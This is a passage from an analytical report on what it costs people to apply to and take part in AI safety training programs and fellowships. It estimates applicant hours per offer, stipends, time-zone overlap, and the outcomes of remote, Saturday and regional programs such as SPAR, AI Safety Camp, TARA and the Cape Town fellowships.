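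### Expected hours per offer

Someone rejected after the first form loses an evening, while someone who reaches the final round may lose several weekends. One way to compare programs is to work out how many hours of applying go into each offer. Multiply the hours each stage takes by the chance of reaching it, add up the results, and divide by the chance of an offer:

Expected hours per offer = (h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …) ÷ q

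Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the lengths of the stages in hours, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of reaching the second and third stages, and q is the chance of an offer. The first stage counts in full because every applicant does it.

ARENA 6.0 chose 31 people from about 280 applications, so q was about 11%. ARENA hasn't published how many people reached each stage, so the table's figures of 120 people taking the coding test and 60 having an interview are assumptions. The lengths of the test and the interview are also assumptions.

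| Stage | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 280 | 1.5 | 420 |
| Coding test | 120 | 1.5 | 180 |
| Interview | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| All stages | | | 630 |

The average applicant spends 2.25 hours applying and has an 11% chance of an offer, so applicants together spend about 20 hours for each offer made. The successful applicant spends only 3.5 of those hours, and eight unsuccessful applicants spend the other 17 or so.

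The form accounts for two-thirds of the total, so the guesses about later stages don't matter much. If everyone spent 170 minutes on the form, as the ARENA 7.0 applicant did, the figure would rise to about 32 hours.

### Applying to five programs

Most people who are serious about changing career will apply to more than one program. Suppose someone applies to ARENA and four research fellowships, and each fellowship starts with a three-hour form. A third of applicants go on to six hours of tests, and a tenth of all applicants reach three hours of interviews and tasks set by mentors. Each fellowship accepts 5% of applicants, which is close to MATS's rate.

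These lengths are not extreme. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 17.5 hours on a successful application to Astra: three on the form, two on a coding test, seven on a work test, five on a research assessment and half an hour in an interview.

The next table compares a typical applicant with a strong one. It assumes the strong applicant has a 70% chance of reaching each fellowship's tests and a 35% chance of reaching its final round. For ARENA, it assumes the strong applicant has an 80% chance of reaching the coding test and a 50% chance of an interview.

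| | Typical applicant | Strong applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer from ARENA | 11% | 30% |
| Chance of an offer from each fellowship | 5% | 15% |
| Expected hours for all five | 23 | 36 |
| Expected number of offers | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Expected hours per offer | 75 | 40 |
| Chance of at least one offer | 28% | 63% |

The last row treats the five decisions as independent. In practice, programs look for similar things, so an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others, and the true chances are lower.

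The strong applicant spends fewer hours per offer but more hours in total, because doing well leads to more tests. Someone who reached the final stage of all five would spend about 52 hours.

### Ten spare hours a week

A person with a full-time job and a family might have ten hours a week to spare, if they give up most other things. At that rate, the typical applicant's 23 hours would take more than two weeks, and 52 hours would take about five. The 75 hours per offer would take seven or eight weeks, spread over about three rounds of applying.

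Deadlines make this harder because programs don't spread their tests evenly. The next table compares the work at some stages with the spare time an applicant has before the deadline. It assumes three hours for the MATS form, six stream applications at half an hour each, and the 2025 task length for Nanda's stream.

| Stage | Hours needed | Time allowed | Share of spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 form | 1.5 | 15 days | 7% |
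| MATS general application, January 2027 cohort | 3 | 19 days | 11% |
| MATS tests and streams, autumn 2026 cohort | 6 | About a week | 60% |
| Nanda's task, summer 2026 cohort | 12–20 | At least 29 days | 29–48% |

By this measure, the week of tests is tighter than Nanda's much longer task. Someone with a sick child or a work deadline that week could miss the tests altogether, while a student with 40 free hours would have time for another 20 streams. The long task is still hard for a tired person, who will get less research done in two hours on a weeknight than in two hours on a free morning.

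### Why the cost can deter able people

A demanding application may put off able candidates, not only people who aren't serious. For *The Selection of Talent*, Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021) ran a field experiment with an employer in Ethiopia, offering some job seekers a small payment for applying. The payment attracted more talented applicants. They estimated, using a model fitted to the results, that applying was expensive for job seekers, and more expensive for abler ones.

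Their explanation for this pattern is that able people who find it easy to apply get jobs quickly and stop searching, so the able people still looking are more likely to be those who find it hard to apply. In a second experiment, local recruiters underestimated how much the payments would help, which could explain why employers rarely offer them.

Something similar could happen in AI safety. An able graduate with free evenings can apply to every program and will probably get into one within a year, while an equally able engineer with two children might apply once, be rejected, and not try again. After a few years, many of the able people still outside the field would be those with the least time to apply. Nobody has tested this. The Ethiopian experiment concerned an ordinary job and a cash payment, so it can't show how many AI safety applicants would respond to money.

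Even small costs can change decisions with large consequences. In 1997 the ACT, an American college admissions test, began sending students' scores to four colleges for free instead of three, while each extra report still cost $6. Students then sent their scores to more colleges, and those from low-income families went on to attend more selective ones (Pallais 2015, *Small Differences That Matter*). Saving $6 can't have mattered much next to the value of a better degree, so students may have taken the three free reports as a hint about how many colleges to apply to. If so, a program's instructions could also affect how much people attempt.

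Strong applicants can also underestimate their chances. The strong applicant in the earlier table faces about 40 hours of applications per offer, but one who thinks they are typical will expect 75 and may reasonably decide to spend the time on their current career instead. Recruiters also approach experienced engineers directly about other jobs, and may ask for much less work.

One person who began moving into AI safety in March 2025 spent about seven months prioritising applications for jobs and fellowships. They came to feel they were learning to look competent rather than becoming competent, and now advise people who keep getting rejected to help existing projects instead. They also suggested first-round forms that take under 15 minutes. Someone else replied that work tests had made them a better writer and taught them what different organisations do. Both people had applied, so their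 accounts don't cover those who saw the form and decided not to.

### What a long task can reveal

The best argument for a long task is that it lets someone without credentials show what they can do. If MATS staff spent five minutes on each of the 2,210 applications for summer 2026, they would need 184 hours. At that speed, a reader is likely to rely on quick signals, such as a well-known university, a famous employer or a referee they recognise. A short form could help a Stanford graduate more than a self-taught programmer in Nairobi, who would have few such signals to list.

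A 12-hour research task gives the programmer something better to submit. Nanda says he wants the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper, and his results partly support this. Of 33 fellows in the four cohorts before autumn 2025, seven were undergraduates, five were former software engineers, two had been traders and one had been an entrepreneur. In one of those cohorts, five of the eight fellows had little experience in his research area. So a long task doesn't exclude everyone from outside academia, though the figures don't show how many had jobs or children when they applied.

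Nanda also tried to make the task useful to people who don't get in. Applicants try a realistic piece of research, and some unsuccessful ones have told him they enjoyed it enough to want a research career. For them, the 12 hours were partly training. But a parent who gave up three weekends and learned mainly that they hadn't been chosen might not have found the task useful.

Long application tasks can shift the advantage from people with credentials to people with spare time. Programs can reduce both advantages by changing when they set the task and who has to do it.

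### Putting the short stages first

By this formula, putting a short task before a long one reduces the average time applicants spend. If every applicant does a 12-hour task, the average is 12 hours. If everyone first does a two-hour task and only the best quarter go on to the long one, the average falls to five hours. But the short task may screen out some people who would do well on the long one. A program could test this by inviting a random 20 of those who fail the short task to do the long one anyway and checking whether any do well.

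MATS (2026) shortened its general application for the summer 2026 cohort and said that most people finished it in one to two hours. Its estimate for the January 2027 cohort was back up to "a few hours", so the shorter form may not have given staff enough information.

A shorter form also attracts more people, which reduces the total time saved. Completed applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210 in the round when MATS shortened its form. If the old form took three hours and the new one an hour and a half, applicants as a group spent about 3,900 hours before and 3,300 after, a saving of about 15% even though each person's time halved. MATS did consider about 900 more people, which is a benefit if the old form's length had put some of them off. But each applicant's chance falls when more people compete for a similar number of places.

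### One application for several mentors or programs

In 2025 MATS asked people to submit a pre-application and then at least one separate application to a stream, according to its *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. Since summer 2026, applicants have gone through a shared first stage. Some mentors have also shared a single application, so an applicant writes one set of answers that every mentor in the group can consider. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes one such "megastream" of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations, and MATS ran a similar stream for Anthropic's mentors in autumn.

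A shared application saves the most time for people who would otherwise apply to only one or two mentors. A busy engineer who submits one application to ten mentors is seen by as many of them as a student who fills in ten forms. Mentors can't ask questions specific to their own work, however, so sharing suits groups with similar needs better than, say, a mathematician and a biosecurity expert.

Programs can also share tests. yeedrag found that Astra and MATS accept the same coding score and references, which saved two hours and spared the referees a second request. If all four fellowships in the earlier example shared a two-hour coding test, someone who reached every stage would save six hours. But a poor score would then count against them in all four applications, so a shared test should allow retakes.

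MATS also saves applicants and referees time in smaller ways. People who applied earlier in 2026 can reuse their answers. Referees fill in a form instead of writing a letter, and only for applicants who get past the first stage. These measures don't help first-time applicants with the hardest questions.

### Paying for tests

MATS uses a lighter process for its new Residency, a paid position of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. Applicants send a CV of up to two pages, two references, some short answers and a piece of existing work. MATS then invites shortlisted applicants to an interview or a paid work test. Experienced researchers can submit existing work quickly, but asking for it wouldn't suit a fellowship for newcomers, who may have none.

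Fellowships could also afford to pay applicants for tests. If 250 applicants each spent four hours on mentors' tests at MATS, paying them $40 an hour, the hourly equivalent of its stipend, would cost $40,000. That is less than a tenth of the cost of the latest stipend rise. Paying only applicants who have passed a first stage would also discourage people from applying just for the money.

The payment would be $160 each, enough for an evening or two of childcare or to replace a lost freelance shift. It wouldn't help someone who has money but no free hours, such as a hospital doctor on a busy rota. A shorter test or a later deadline would help them more.

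### More time, and honest estimates of it

The Residency's application stays open for more than nine weeks, from 25 August to 31 October. MATS left the summer 2026 fellowship open for about a month and the January 2027 one for less than three weeks. A long window suits people who can work on an application only at weekends, but it delays every later stage. The Residency sends offers in late December for a start in early 2027, which works because start dates are flexible. With a fixed start date, the same schedule would leave fellows less time to serve out a notice period or get a visa.

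Giving people more notice of the tests would be an easier change. If MATS announced the week of its tests when applications opened, an engineer could keep a weekend clear or book a day's holiday. Letting applicants choose between two weeks would help those who are travelling or on call.

Time estimates help only if applicants believe that others keep to them. ARENA could replace its open-ended final question with a short extract to comment on, so that spending an extra hour on it would add little. A timed online test enforces the limit, but a parent alone with a baby may not get 90 uninterrupted minutes. Programs that use one should let applicants pause it or ask for another attempt.

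Programs could also publish how many people reached each stage in the last round and how long applicants took. ARENA already publishes the number of applications and places, and would only need to add how many people took the coding test and how many had an interview. Applicants could then put their own odds into the formula and decide which programs were worth the time to apply.

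## Do remote and part-time programs remove the barriers?

Someone who joins an online program doesn't need a visa, a flight or a room in London. If the program is also part-time, they don't need to leave their job. But some online programs are full-time. An engineer in Recife who does one of these fellowships from home avoids the move but still has to give up a salary or arrange leave.

### Research alongside a job

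The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), run by the nonprofit Kairos, is remote and part-time. Fellows spend 5 to 20 hours a week for three months on a project under a mentor, who might work at Google DeepMind or a university. SPAR offered more than 130 projects for the round from 16 February to 16 May 2026, about 45 on policy and about 58 on aligning, testing and controlling AI models (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *SPAR Spring 2026*). SPAR accepts people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and many past fellows had never done research before joining.

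SPAR sent its decisions between 2 and 6 February, 10 to 14 days before the program started. At MATS, a gap that short would rule out nearly everyone with a notice period, but SPAR fellows don't have to resign from their jobs.

An engineer who spent ten hours a week on SPAR would do about 130 hours of research, roughly a quarter of the 480 hours a MATS fellow works in 12 weeks. Twenty hours a week would bring the total to about 260, but would mean a 60-hour week for someone with a full-time job. That much time is realistic mainly for students and people who work part-time.

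Kairos reports 309 fellows on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or nearly four per project. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. A mentor who gives two hours to four fellows has half an hour for each if they meet separately, while MATS fellows can expect at least an hour. The technical people surveyed in Australia and New Zealand complained most about a lack of mentorship, so half an hour a week could still be a large improvement for them.

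SPAR doesn't appear to pay its fellows. Its 2026 call lists no stipend, and its 2025 listing for mentors, *Mentor*, describes the program as "volunteer". SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes at its Demo Day, an online event where fellows present their results, but few fellows can win one.

SPAR is easier to get into than MATS, which accepts 4 to 5% of applicants. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Taking the midpoint of each range, the chance per application fell from about 9% to about 5%, perhaps because people apply first to the projects that suit them best. Applying widely still seems to help, which again favours people with free evenings, although those who apply widely may also have more of the skills that mentors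 want.

The most popular SPAR project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR puts a badge on projects with fewer applications, so a busy engineer could spend one evening applying to two of them.

The 309 fellows lived in 55 countries, which suggests that the program reaches well beyond the hubs. Kairos doesn't report how many had jobs or children, so the figures can't show how well the program reaches mid-career people.

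### A cheap program that nearly closed

AI Safety Camp also runs online for three months, from January to April, but it relies less on established mentors. Project leads propose a project, choose a team and spend at least ten hours a week on the project. They need some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate. Team members also work ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings, according to an unsigned summary, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

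AI Safety Camp recruits project leads through an open call, so it can grow without competing for the time of well-known researchers. However, a newcomer may learn from someone only slightly more experienced. The camp's 2026 projects ranged from testing tools that monitor language models to starting a YouTube channel about AI risk, so a video editor could join as well as a programmer.

AI Safety Camp had 251 participants across its first eight editions and 130 in the ninth, in early 2024. By then it was in financial trouble. Some of its grants had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to pay it back, according to the camp. One of the three staff left, and the other two ran the ninth edition as volunteers. Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they would not run a tenth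 without funding.

The organisers raised about $57,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and the tenth edition went ahead in 2025. A minimal edition needed $58,000, almost all of it for two organisers' salaries over four months. That is about what MATS will pay three fellows in stipends for its January 2027 cohort.

The camp wasn't easy to fund, despite its low costs. Oliver Habryka, who assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was excited about only a small fraction of the research leads and thought the leads were weaker than in earlier years. The organisers thought the camp didn't fit Coefficient Giving's grants because it wasn't based at a university and didn't select "highly promising young people". If they were right, the camp's openness to older and less conventional applicants made it harder to fund.

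AI Safety Camp ran its eleventh edition in 2026, but the organisers had no money for stipends. They said that if they received a grant, they could pay stipends only to participants in low-income countries. For the twelfth edition, the camp sought up to $126,000 for basic costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $90,000 in donations made by the end of March 2026.

### What does each new researcher cost?

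AI Safety Camp commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to survey and interview its alumni. In January 2024, the camp reported a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

At that rate, a minimal edition costing $58,000 would produce between two and five new researchers, or 1.5 to 4% of the ninth edition's 130 participants. A fuller version with stipends, which the organisers priced at $313,000 for 160 people, would produce between 10 and 26. The estimate is fairly believable because it doesn't require the camp to change many careers. But it was only a first result, and funders shouldn't rely on it heavily.

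Arb wasn't fully independent of the camp, which paid for the work and lists Arb among the organisations its alumni started. Arb did put someone with no connection to the camp in charge.

The estimate also depends on how many alumni would have become researchers anyway. One alumnus, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp. Another, who started AI Standards Lab from a camp project, guessed he would have entered at least a year later. If his guess is right, the camp only sped up his career, so counting each of them as a new researcher would overstate the camp's effect.

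A commenter on the announcement objected that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, so the number of researchers is a poor measure of a program's worth. The commenter also found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, replied that most of the camp's value comes from what people learn, and that alumni have published much more since leaving. Past results may not predict later ones, because the camp has moved over the years from established mentors towards less experienced leads.

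The estimate counts funding but not participants' time, which makes up most of the resources that go into a remote program. The camp is cheap for donors largely because participants work for free. If 130 people each work ten hours a week for 13 weeks, their roughly 17,000 hours are worth about $676,000 at $40 an hour, the hourly equivalent of the MATS stipend. That is nearly 12 times the cost of a minimal edition.

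### Full-time work from home

Several full-time programs also let people work from home. Anthropic lets fellows work remotely for the same pay as those in its offices, so a parent in Leeds can take part without moving. But even remote fellows need the right to work in the United States, the UK or Canada, which excludes an engineer in Hyderabad who doesn't have it.

Anthropic probably limits the countries because it pays fellows and gives them benefits, which makes it subject to each country's tax and employment law. SPAR can accept people in 55 countries more easily because it doesn't pay them.

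Fellows who work from home might also have less contact with mentors, who visit the shared offices in Berkeley and London. Anthropic asks applicants how much time they could spend in either place, full-time or part-time, so a parent who can manage only one week in London has reason to mention it.

OpenAI also gives its remote fellows a monthly stipend and a mentor. Its announcement doesn't limit where remote fellows can live, though it refers applicants to the application form for the eligibility rules.

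AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* describes a smaller, fully remote program that the company runs with the AI Alignment Foundation. Six fellows work full-time for eight weeks and each receive $12,000, or $1,500 a week, which is close to the rate at MATS. A research manager works with their team every day. So remote programs can pay well, but this one has only six places, compared with SPAR's 309 unpaid ones.

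ARENA planned an online version of its bootcamp for January 2024, alongside the London one. It expected 20 to 40 people online and 10 to 15 in London. Both groups would take the same admission tests, with a higher bar for London because it had fewer places. Online participants would hear a short lecture each day, do programming exercises, preferably in pairs, and submit their work for feedback.

For its 2024 online version, ARENA expected people to work more slowly at home, so it planned to mark the essential exercises and make each day depend less on the one before. ARENA now says it requires full attendance partly because the parts of the course build on one another. The 2024 plan suggests that it could loosen those links when necessary, though the course would cover less. But the online version was still unpaid and full-time for three or four weeks, so it would have helped a student in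 Nairobi much more than an employee there.

### When working days don't overlap

Remote fellows still have to talk to their mentors and teammates, and time zones limit when they can. In January, people who work from nine to five in Sydney and San Francisco share three working hours, and people in Nairobi and London share five. Sydney and London share none, and neither do Nairobi and San Francisco.

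Sydney's working day overlaps with San Francisco's for three hours, but on only four days a week, because Monday morning in Sydney is Sunday afternoon in San Francisco. The overlap shrinks to one hour in July, because the two cities change their clocks in opposite directions.

Full-time fellows wait longer for answers when their working hours don't overlap with their mentor's. If a fellow in Nairobi gets stuck at 9 a.m. and writes to a mentor in San Francisco, it is 10 p.m. the previous day there. The mentor replies at 9 a.m., which is 8 p.m. in Nairobi, and the fellow reads the reply the next morning, a full day after asking. A fellow who shares an office with their mentor might get an answer over lunch. Anthropic's limit to three countries doesn't avoid this problem, since a fellow in Leeds and a mentor in San Francisco share no working hours.

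People with jobs, however, are busy during their own working day, so they have to meet mentors in the evening or at the weekend. The table shows both kinds of overlap in January, counting a working day as nine to five and an evening as seven to ten.

| Fellow's home | Working day shared with London | Working day shared with San Francisco | Evening that falls in London's working day | Evening that falls in San Francisco's working day |
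|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | None | 3 hours | 2 hours | None |
| Hyderabad | 2.5 hours | None | 3 hours | None |
| Nairobi | 5 hours | None | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Lagos | 7 hours | None | None | 3 hours |
| Recife | 5 hours | 3 hours | None | 3 hours |

A full-time fellow in Lagos would do better with a mentor in London, and someone in Lagos with a day job would do better with one in San Francisco. In Sydney, a full-time fellow would do better with San Francisco and someone with a day job with London. Every city in the table has at least two evening hours in common with one of the hubs, so a weekly meeting is usually possible if the fellow can choose the mentor's location. Arranging one is much harder for a parent who puts children to bed between seven and nine.

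SPAR publishes how many hours a fellow should work but no fixed meeting times, so the times probably depend on the mentor. AI Safety Camp says that participants can work from their own time zone alongside a degree or a job. But the weekly meeting has to suit the whole team, and a team with members in Sydney, London and San Francisco can't find an hour when all three are at work or free in the evening. SPAR could list each mentor's time zone and usual meeting hours with the project, so that applicants could avoid projects whose meetings they couldn't attend.

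Live events happen at the same moment for everyone, whatever their time zone. SPAR (2025) held its spring Demo Day on a Sunday from 10am to 2:30pm in California, which was 3am to 7:30am on Monday in Sydney and 10:30pm to 3am in Hyderabad. The event included a career fair with MATS, Constellation and other organisations, so people in Sydney had to get up in the night to meet possible employers. A second, shorter session 12 hours later would help if enough employers attended.

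### Income and contacts

The next table shows how five remote options affect the incomes of the engineer on $150,000 and the researcher on $20,000 if they keep their jobs during part-time programs and take unpaid leave for full-time ones.

| Program | Length | Weekly hours | Engineer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 | No change | No change |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 3 months | About 10 | No change | No change |
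| ARENA online, as planned for 2024 | 4 weeks | Full-time | Loses $11,500 | Loses $1,500 |
| AIAF Fellowship | 8 weeks | Full-time | Loses $11,100 | Gains $8,900 |
| Anthropic, from home | 4 months | 40 | Gains $16,700 | Gains $60,100, with the right to work |

The engineer avoids the $15,400 shortfall and the risk of a long job search after the program by choosing SPAR over MATS. The researcher would give up a MATS stipend that nearly doubles that year's income. An unpaid remote program therefore helps well-paid people who can't leave their jobs more than it helps people with low salaries.

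Small stipends could reduce that difference. In better-funded years, AI Safety Camp planned to pay $1,000 to each team member who said it would help. That is more than two and a half weeks' pay for the researcher and less than two days' pay for the engineer, so limiting stipends to low-income countries is a sensible use of scarce money. The organisers also think stipends help participants stay committed, because unpaid participants have less to lose by dropping out when work gets busy.

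People who keep their jobs can face the same contract problems as those on unpaid leave, so a SPAR fellow who works for an AI company should ask their employer before publishing anything.

Remote fellows also meet fewer people by chance. SPAR arranges online coffee chats and some in-person meetups, and its 2025 Demo Day lasted four and a half hours. MATS serves lunch and dinner on weekdays, so a fellow there could eat up to 120 meals with colleagues in 12 weeks. Someone who already knows people in the field may not miss this contact much, but a career changer in Lima who needs a referee will probably miss it more, though their mentor can become their first referee.

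### Do people go on to jobs or other programs?

SPAR reports that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints and that some fellows have found jobs in AI safety. One fellow says Google offered her a safety role during the program, and she started as it ended. SPAR's public pages give no count of fellows who found such jobs, and accounts like hers don't show whether the fellow would have been hired without the program.

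AI Safety Camp has a longer record. According to the unsigned summary, its alumni have found 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. About 400 people took part in the first nine editions, so that is roughly one job for every ten participants. The share of participants who found jobs could be higher, because the organisers list only the positions they know about, or lower, because some alumni may have held more than one. Six alumni worked at Apollo Research when the organisers checked, including both of its co-founders. The list goes back to the camp's early years, when it sometimes met in person and had few competitors, so it may overstate what an online edition achieves now.

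The camp has reached people in mid-career. One participant in the 2026 edition, who had worked on national security for the US government, said it had been a big part of his move towards a full-time career in AI safety. But Linsefors mentions a participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

Some people use remote programs as a step towards in-person ones. Linsefors says that some of the camp's participants later attend MATS, and she takes this as evidence that the camp finds promising people before MATS would select them. She may be right, but they may also have become more skilled during the camp, or might have got into MATS on a second try without it. This route may not help someone with a family much. A good SPAR project can strengthen their MATS application, but they would still have to find 12 free weeks or persuade a mentor to make an exception.

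MATS could measure the first part of this path by asking applicants which remote programs they have done and comparing their pass rates. SPAR could go further and try the comparison Thomas-Walters proposes, since SPAR says that accepted and rejected applicants can differ only slightly. If 15% of accepted fellows and 8% of similar rejected applicants had jobs in the field a year later, a hundred people in each group would be too few to rule out chance. Combining three rounds of that size would probably be enough.

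## Can programs be run closer to home or in shorter blocks?

Organisers can run in-person programs without bringing people to Berkeley or London for three months. They can teach at weekends in the participants' own city, set up a fellowship in another part of the world, or keep the hub and shorten the stay.

### A bootcamp on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches ARENA's curriculum to people while they stay in their jobs or degrees. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, argued in *Help Launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)* that ARENA was out of reach for most people in Australia and New Zealand because they would have to go abroad and take a long time off work. He considered a residential bootcamp but estimated that flying and housing people would multiply the budget by five to ten.

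TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes the program's first cohort, which met on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Sessions ran from 9:30am to 5pm and began with an hour-long lecture. Participants programmed in pairs, changing partners every week, and a teaching assistant helped them remotely. They also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes during the week, bringing the total to about 11 hours a week.

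Participants spent three weeks on the basics of neural networks, five on transformers and how to study what happens inside them, three on tests for AI models and three on a project of their own. Each Saturday covered roughly one day of ARENA. The whole ARENA bootcamp would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so TARA taught less than half of the material and left out reinforcement learning. Several participants asked for it, and TARA included it in the 2026 program, which is also 14 weeks long, so other topics probably get less time.

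TARA chose 21 people from 46 applicants, using only their written applications. Each paid a bond of A$150 and got A$165 back for attending at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and finishing a project. Nineteen met both conditions. The attendance rule probably helped people finish, since a parent with a sick child could miss up to four Saturdays. The bond may have helped too, but nobody has run the course without one for comparison. The bond is also a small barrier for someone with no savings, and TARA now waives it for people in financial need.

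According to TARA, 45% of participants were full-time professionals, and the others included students and academic researchers in machine learning. If that figure covers all 21 participants, nine or ten had full-time jobs. Only two people dropped out, so at least seven of those with full-time jobs finished. TARA's reports don't count how many still had the same job at the end, but classes were on Saturdays, so participants had no reason to resign. An engineer earning $150,000 a year could take the course without losing pay, but would lose about $14,400 by taking five weeks of unpaid leave for ARENA.

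### What the graduates did next

Kyriacos set targets when he asked for funding, so it's possible to compare some of them with the results.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 21 |
| Finished the program | At least 80% | 90% |
| Final projects | Over 25% good enough to publish | 2 published after six months |
| Careers after a year | Over 50% in AI safety roles | 9 of 15 tracked had won a role or a fellowship |

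The last result comes from *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes*. Broeren took part in the pilot and now manages the program's technical side. His count is missing four of the 19 graduates. The rate would be 47% if none of them had found a job or fellowship, and 68% if all had. We can't use it to tell whether TARA met its target, because it includes people who had won a fellowship but not a job. At six months, TARA gave separate figures of 29% for AI safety roles and 29% for competitive fellowships. Its examples of fellowships, LASR Labs and SPAR, are very different commitments.

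For the same reason, TARA's 60% can't be compared with the 75% of MATS alumni who work in AI safety or security. MATS also admits people who already have most of the skills that TARA teaches. ARENA would be a better comparison, since it teaches the same material, but someone would have to follow both groups for the same length of time and count the same outcomes. Even then, TARA admitted nearly half of its applicants and ARENA 6.0 about one in nine, so a difference in results could be due entirely to selection.

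On average, the 19 graduates estimated that they would have had a 42% chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone. If they were right, about eight would have finished anyway, and the Saturday program accounts for the other 11. This is a rough estimate, because people who have just finished a hard course with help may underrate what they could have done without it. It also covers only course completion, not whether graduates changed careers.

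Other survey answers are less useful. TARA first reported that 15 of the 19 graduates (79%) were more motivated to work in AI safety, but its 2026 announcement gives 89% for the pilot and doesn't explain the difference.

### The cost of a Saturday place

The pilot cost A$18,880, or A$899 (about US$590) for each of its 21 participants. Most of that was fixed, and each extra participant would have added only A$382 until the group needed a second teaching assistant. With ten participants, the cost would have been about A$1,470 each, so a small city is expensive to serve unless it can share a teaching assistant with another city.

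The figure leaves out the organisers' time, because they were volunteers or had other grants, and both venues were free. An organiser commented on the report that this was why the pilot might look more than 20 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship, and estimated that the format itself cuts costs by a factor of 5 to 15. By that estimate, each place would cost roughly A$1,200 to A$3,600 if the organisers were paid.

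The pilot cost about A$2,100 (US$1,400) for each of the nine people who had won a role or a fellowship. AI Safety Camp's estimate was $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. TARA may well be cheaper, but these figures aren't enough to tell, because the camp pays its organisers out of its budget and was counting researchers, while some of TARA's nine had only won a place on another program.

TARA has since grown to two rounds a year, and it accepted about 75 people in six cities for the first round of 2026. For the second round, it advertised teaching assistant jobs paying A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. If each assistant looks after 26 people, as TARA planned for the first round, their pay comes to about A$560 per participant over 14 weeks.

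### Who can't come on Saturdays

A Saturday program suits people who work Monday to Friday and have someone at home to look after the children. But nurses and shop workers often work on Saturdays, and most nurseries are closed. Observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists couldn't attend. A Sunday group would help some of these people, if a city had enough participants for two groups.

Participants also have to live near one of the cities. The pilot excluded people in Perth and Auckland, as programs in London do, though Kyriacos had suggested that two strong applicants could be enough to start a group in a smaller city. For the second round of 2026, Broeren named twelve possible cities, including Auckland, Manila, Delhi and Hyderabad, and said the choice would depend on demand. If the course runs in Hyderabad, an engineer there with a 90-day notice period could take it without getting a visa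 or telling their employer.

Supporting participants after the course is harder. A teaching assistant can explain why code doesn't run, but participants had no senior researcher to direct their work, and a lack of mentorship was the main complaint of technical people in the Australia and New Zealand survey. TARA concedes that it gave too little support after the course, and it wants more guest talks and introductions to researchers. It sees the course as preparation for programs like MATS and LASR Labs, where graduates face the barriers they avoided at TARA.

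Graduates can move to the hubs more easily from Australia than from most places. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who funded the pilot with donors' money he allocates through Manifund, noted at the time that Australians can get work visas for Britain and the United States relatively easily. The American visa he meant, the E-3, is only for Australians, so a graduate in Hyderabad would need another route or a job at home. Kyriacos hoped that an Australian AI safety institute, which then looked likely, would hire some graduates locally.

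### Fellowships in Cape Town and Nairobi

Some regional programs are full-time and recruit worldwide, so participants from abroad still have to move, but to a different country. From January to April 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. About 1 in 100 applicants got a place, which made the fellowship much harder to get into than MATS.

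Funding limited the number of places. In an appeal for donations, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers put the cost at $20,500 per fellow. They had enough for six but wanted 12 to 15, because they thought six were too few to build a useful network. They also presented Cape Town as an option for researchers who face restrictive visa rules elsewhere. A Nigerian engineer who can't get a J-1 visa could apply there, although South Africa has its own entry rules.

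UCT AI Initiative's *Cooperative Research AI Fellowship* (2025) invited people at any career stage, from undergraduates to professors, and offered $3,000 a month plus accommodation and flights. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, also with housing and travel. The total costs are harder to compare because MATS's computing budget of $8,000 a month per fellow is a limit, not necessarily what fellows spend, and an outside company supplied computing for the Cape Town fellows.

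The researcher earning $20,000 a year would make $4,000 more from three months in Cape Town than from staying at work. The engineer earning $150,000 would lose $28,500, nearly twice the shortfall at MATS. An engineer on a typical salary in Lagos or Nairobi would probably fare more like the researcher, so the stipend may suit the people for whom Cape Town is most convenient.

A regional fellowship can provide colleagues more easily than senior supervisors. The foundation names eight mentors, all at institutions outside Africa, such as Google DeepMind, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Fellows shared an office with each other and with research managers, but probably saw their mentors mostly on video calls. In January, a nine-to-five workday in Cape Town overlaps with one in Pittsburgh by only one hour.

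PIBBSS will also hold its first winter fellowship in Cape Town, for about 20 people from November 2026 to February 2027. It offers the same $3,000 a month with housing, office meals and a return flight, and accepts applicants from every country. It looks mainly for people with a doctorate or similar research experience. If both programs continue, Cape Town could have enough researchers to become a small hub. AI Safety South Africa wants this and says South African universities increasingly need AI safety researchers, which would give some fellows a reason to stay.

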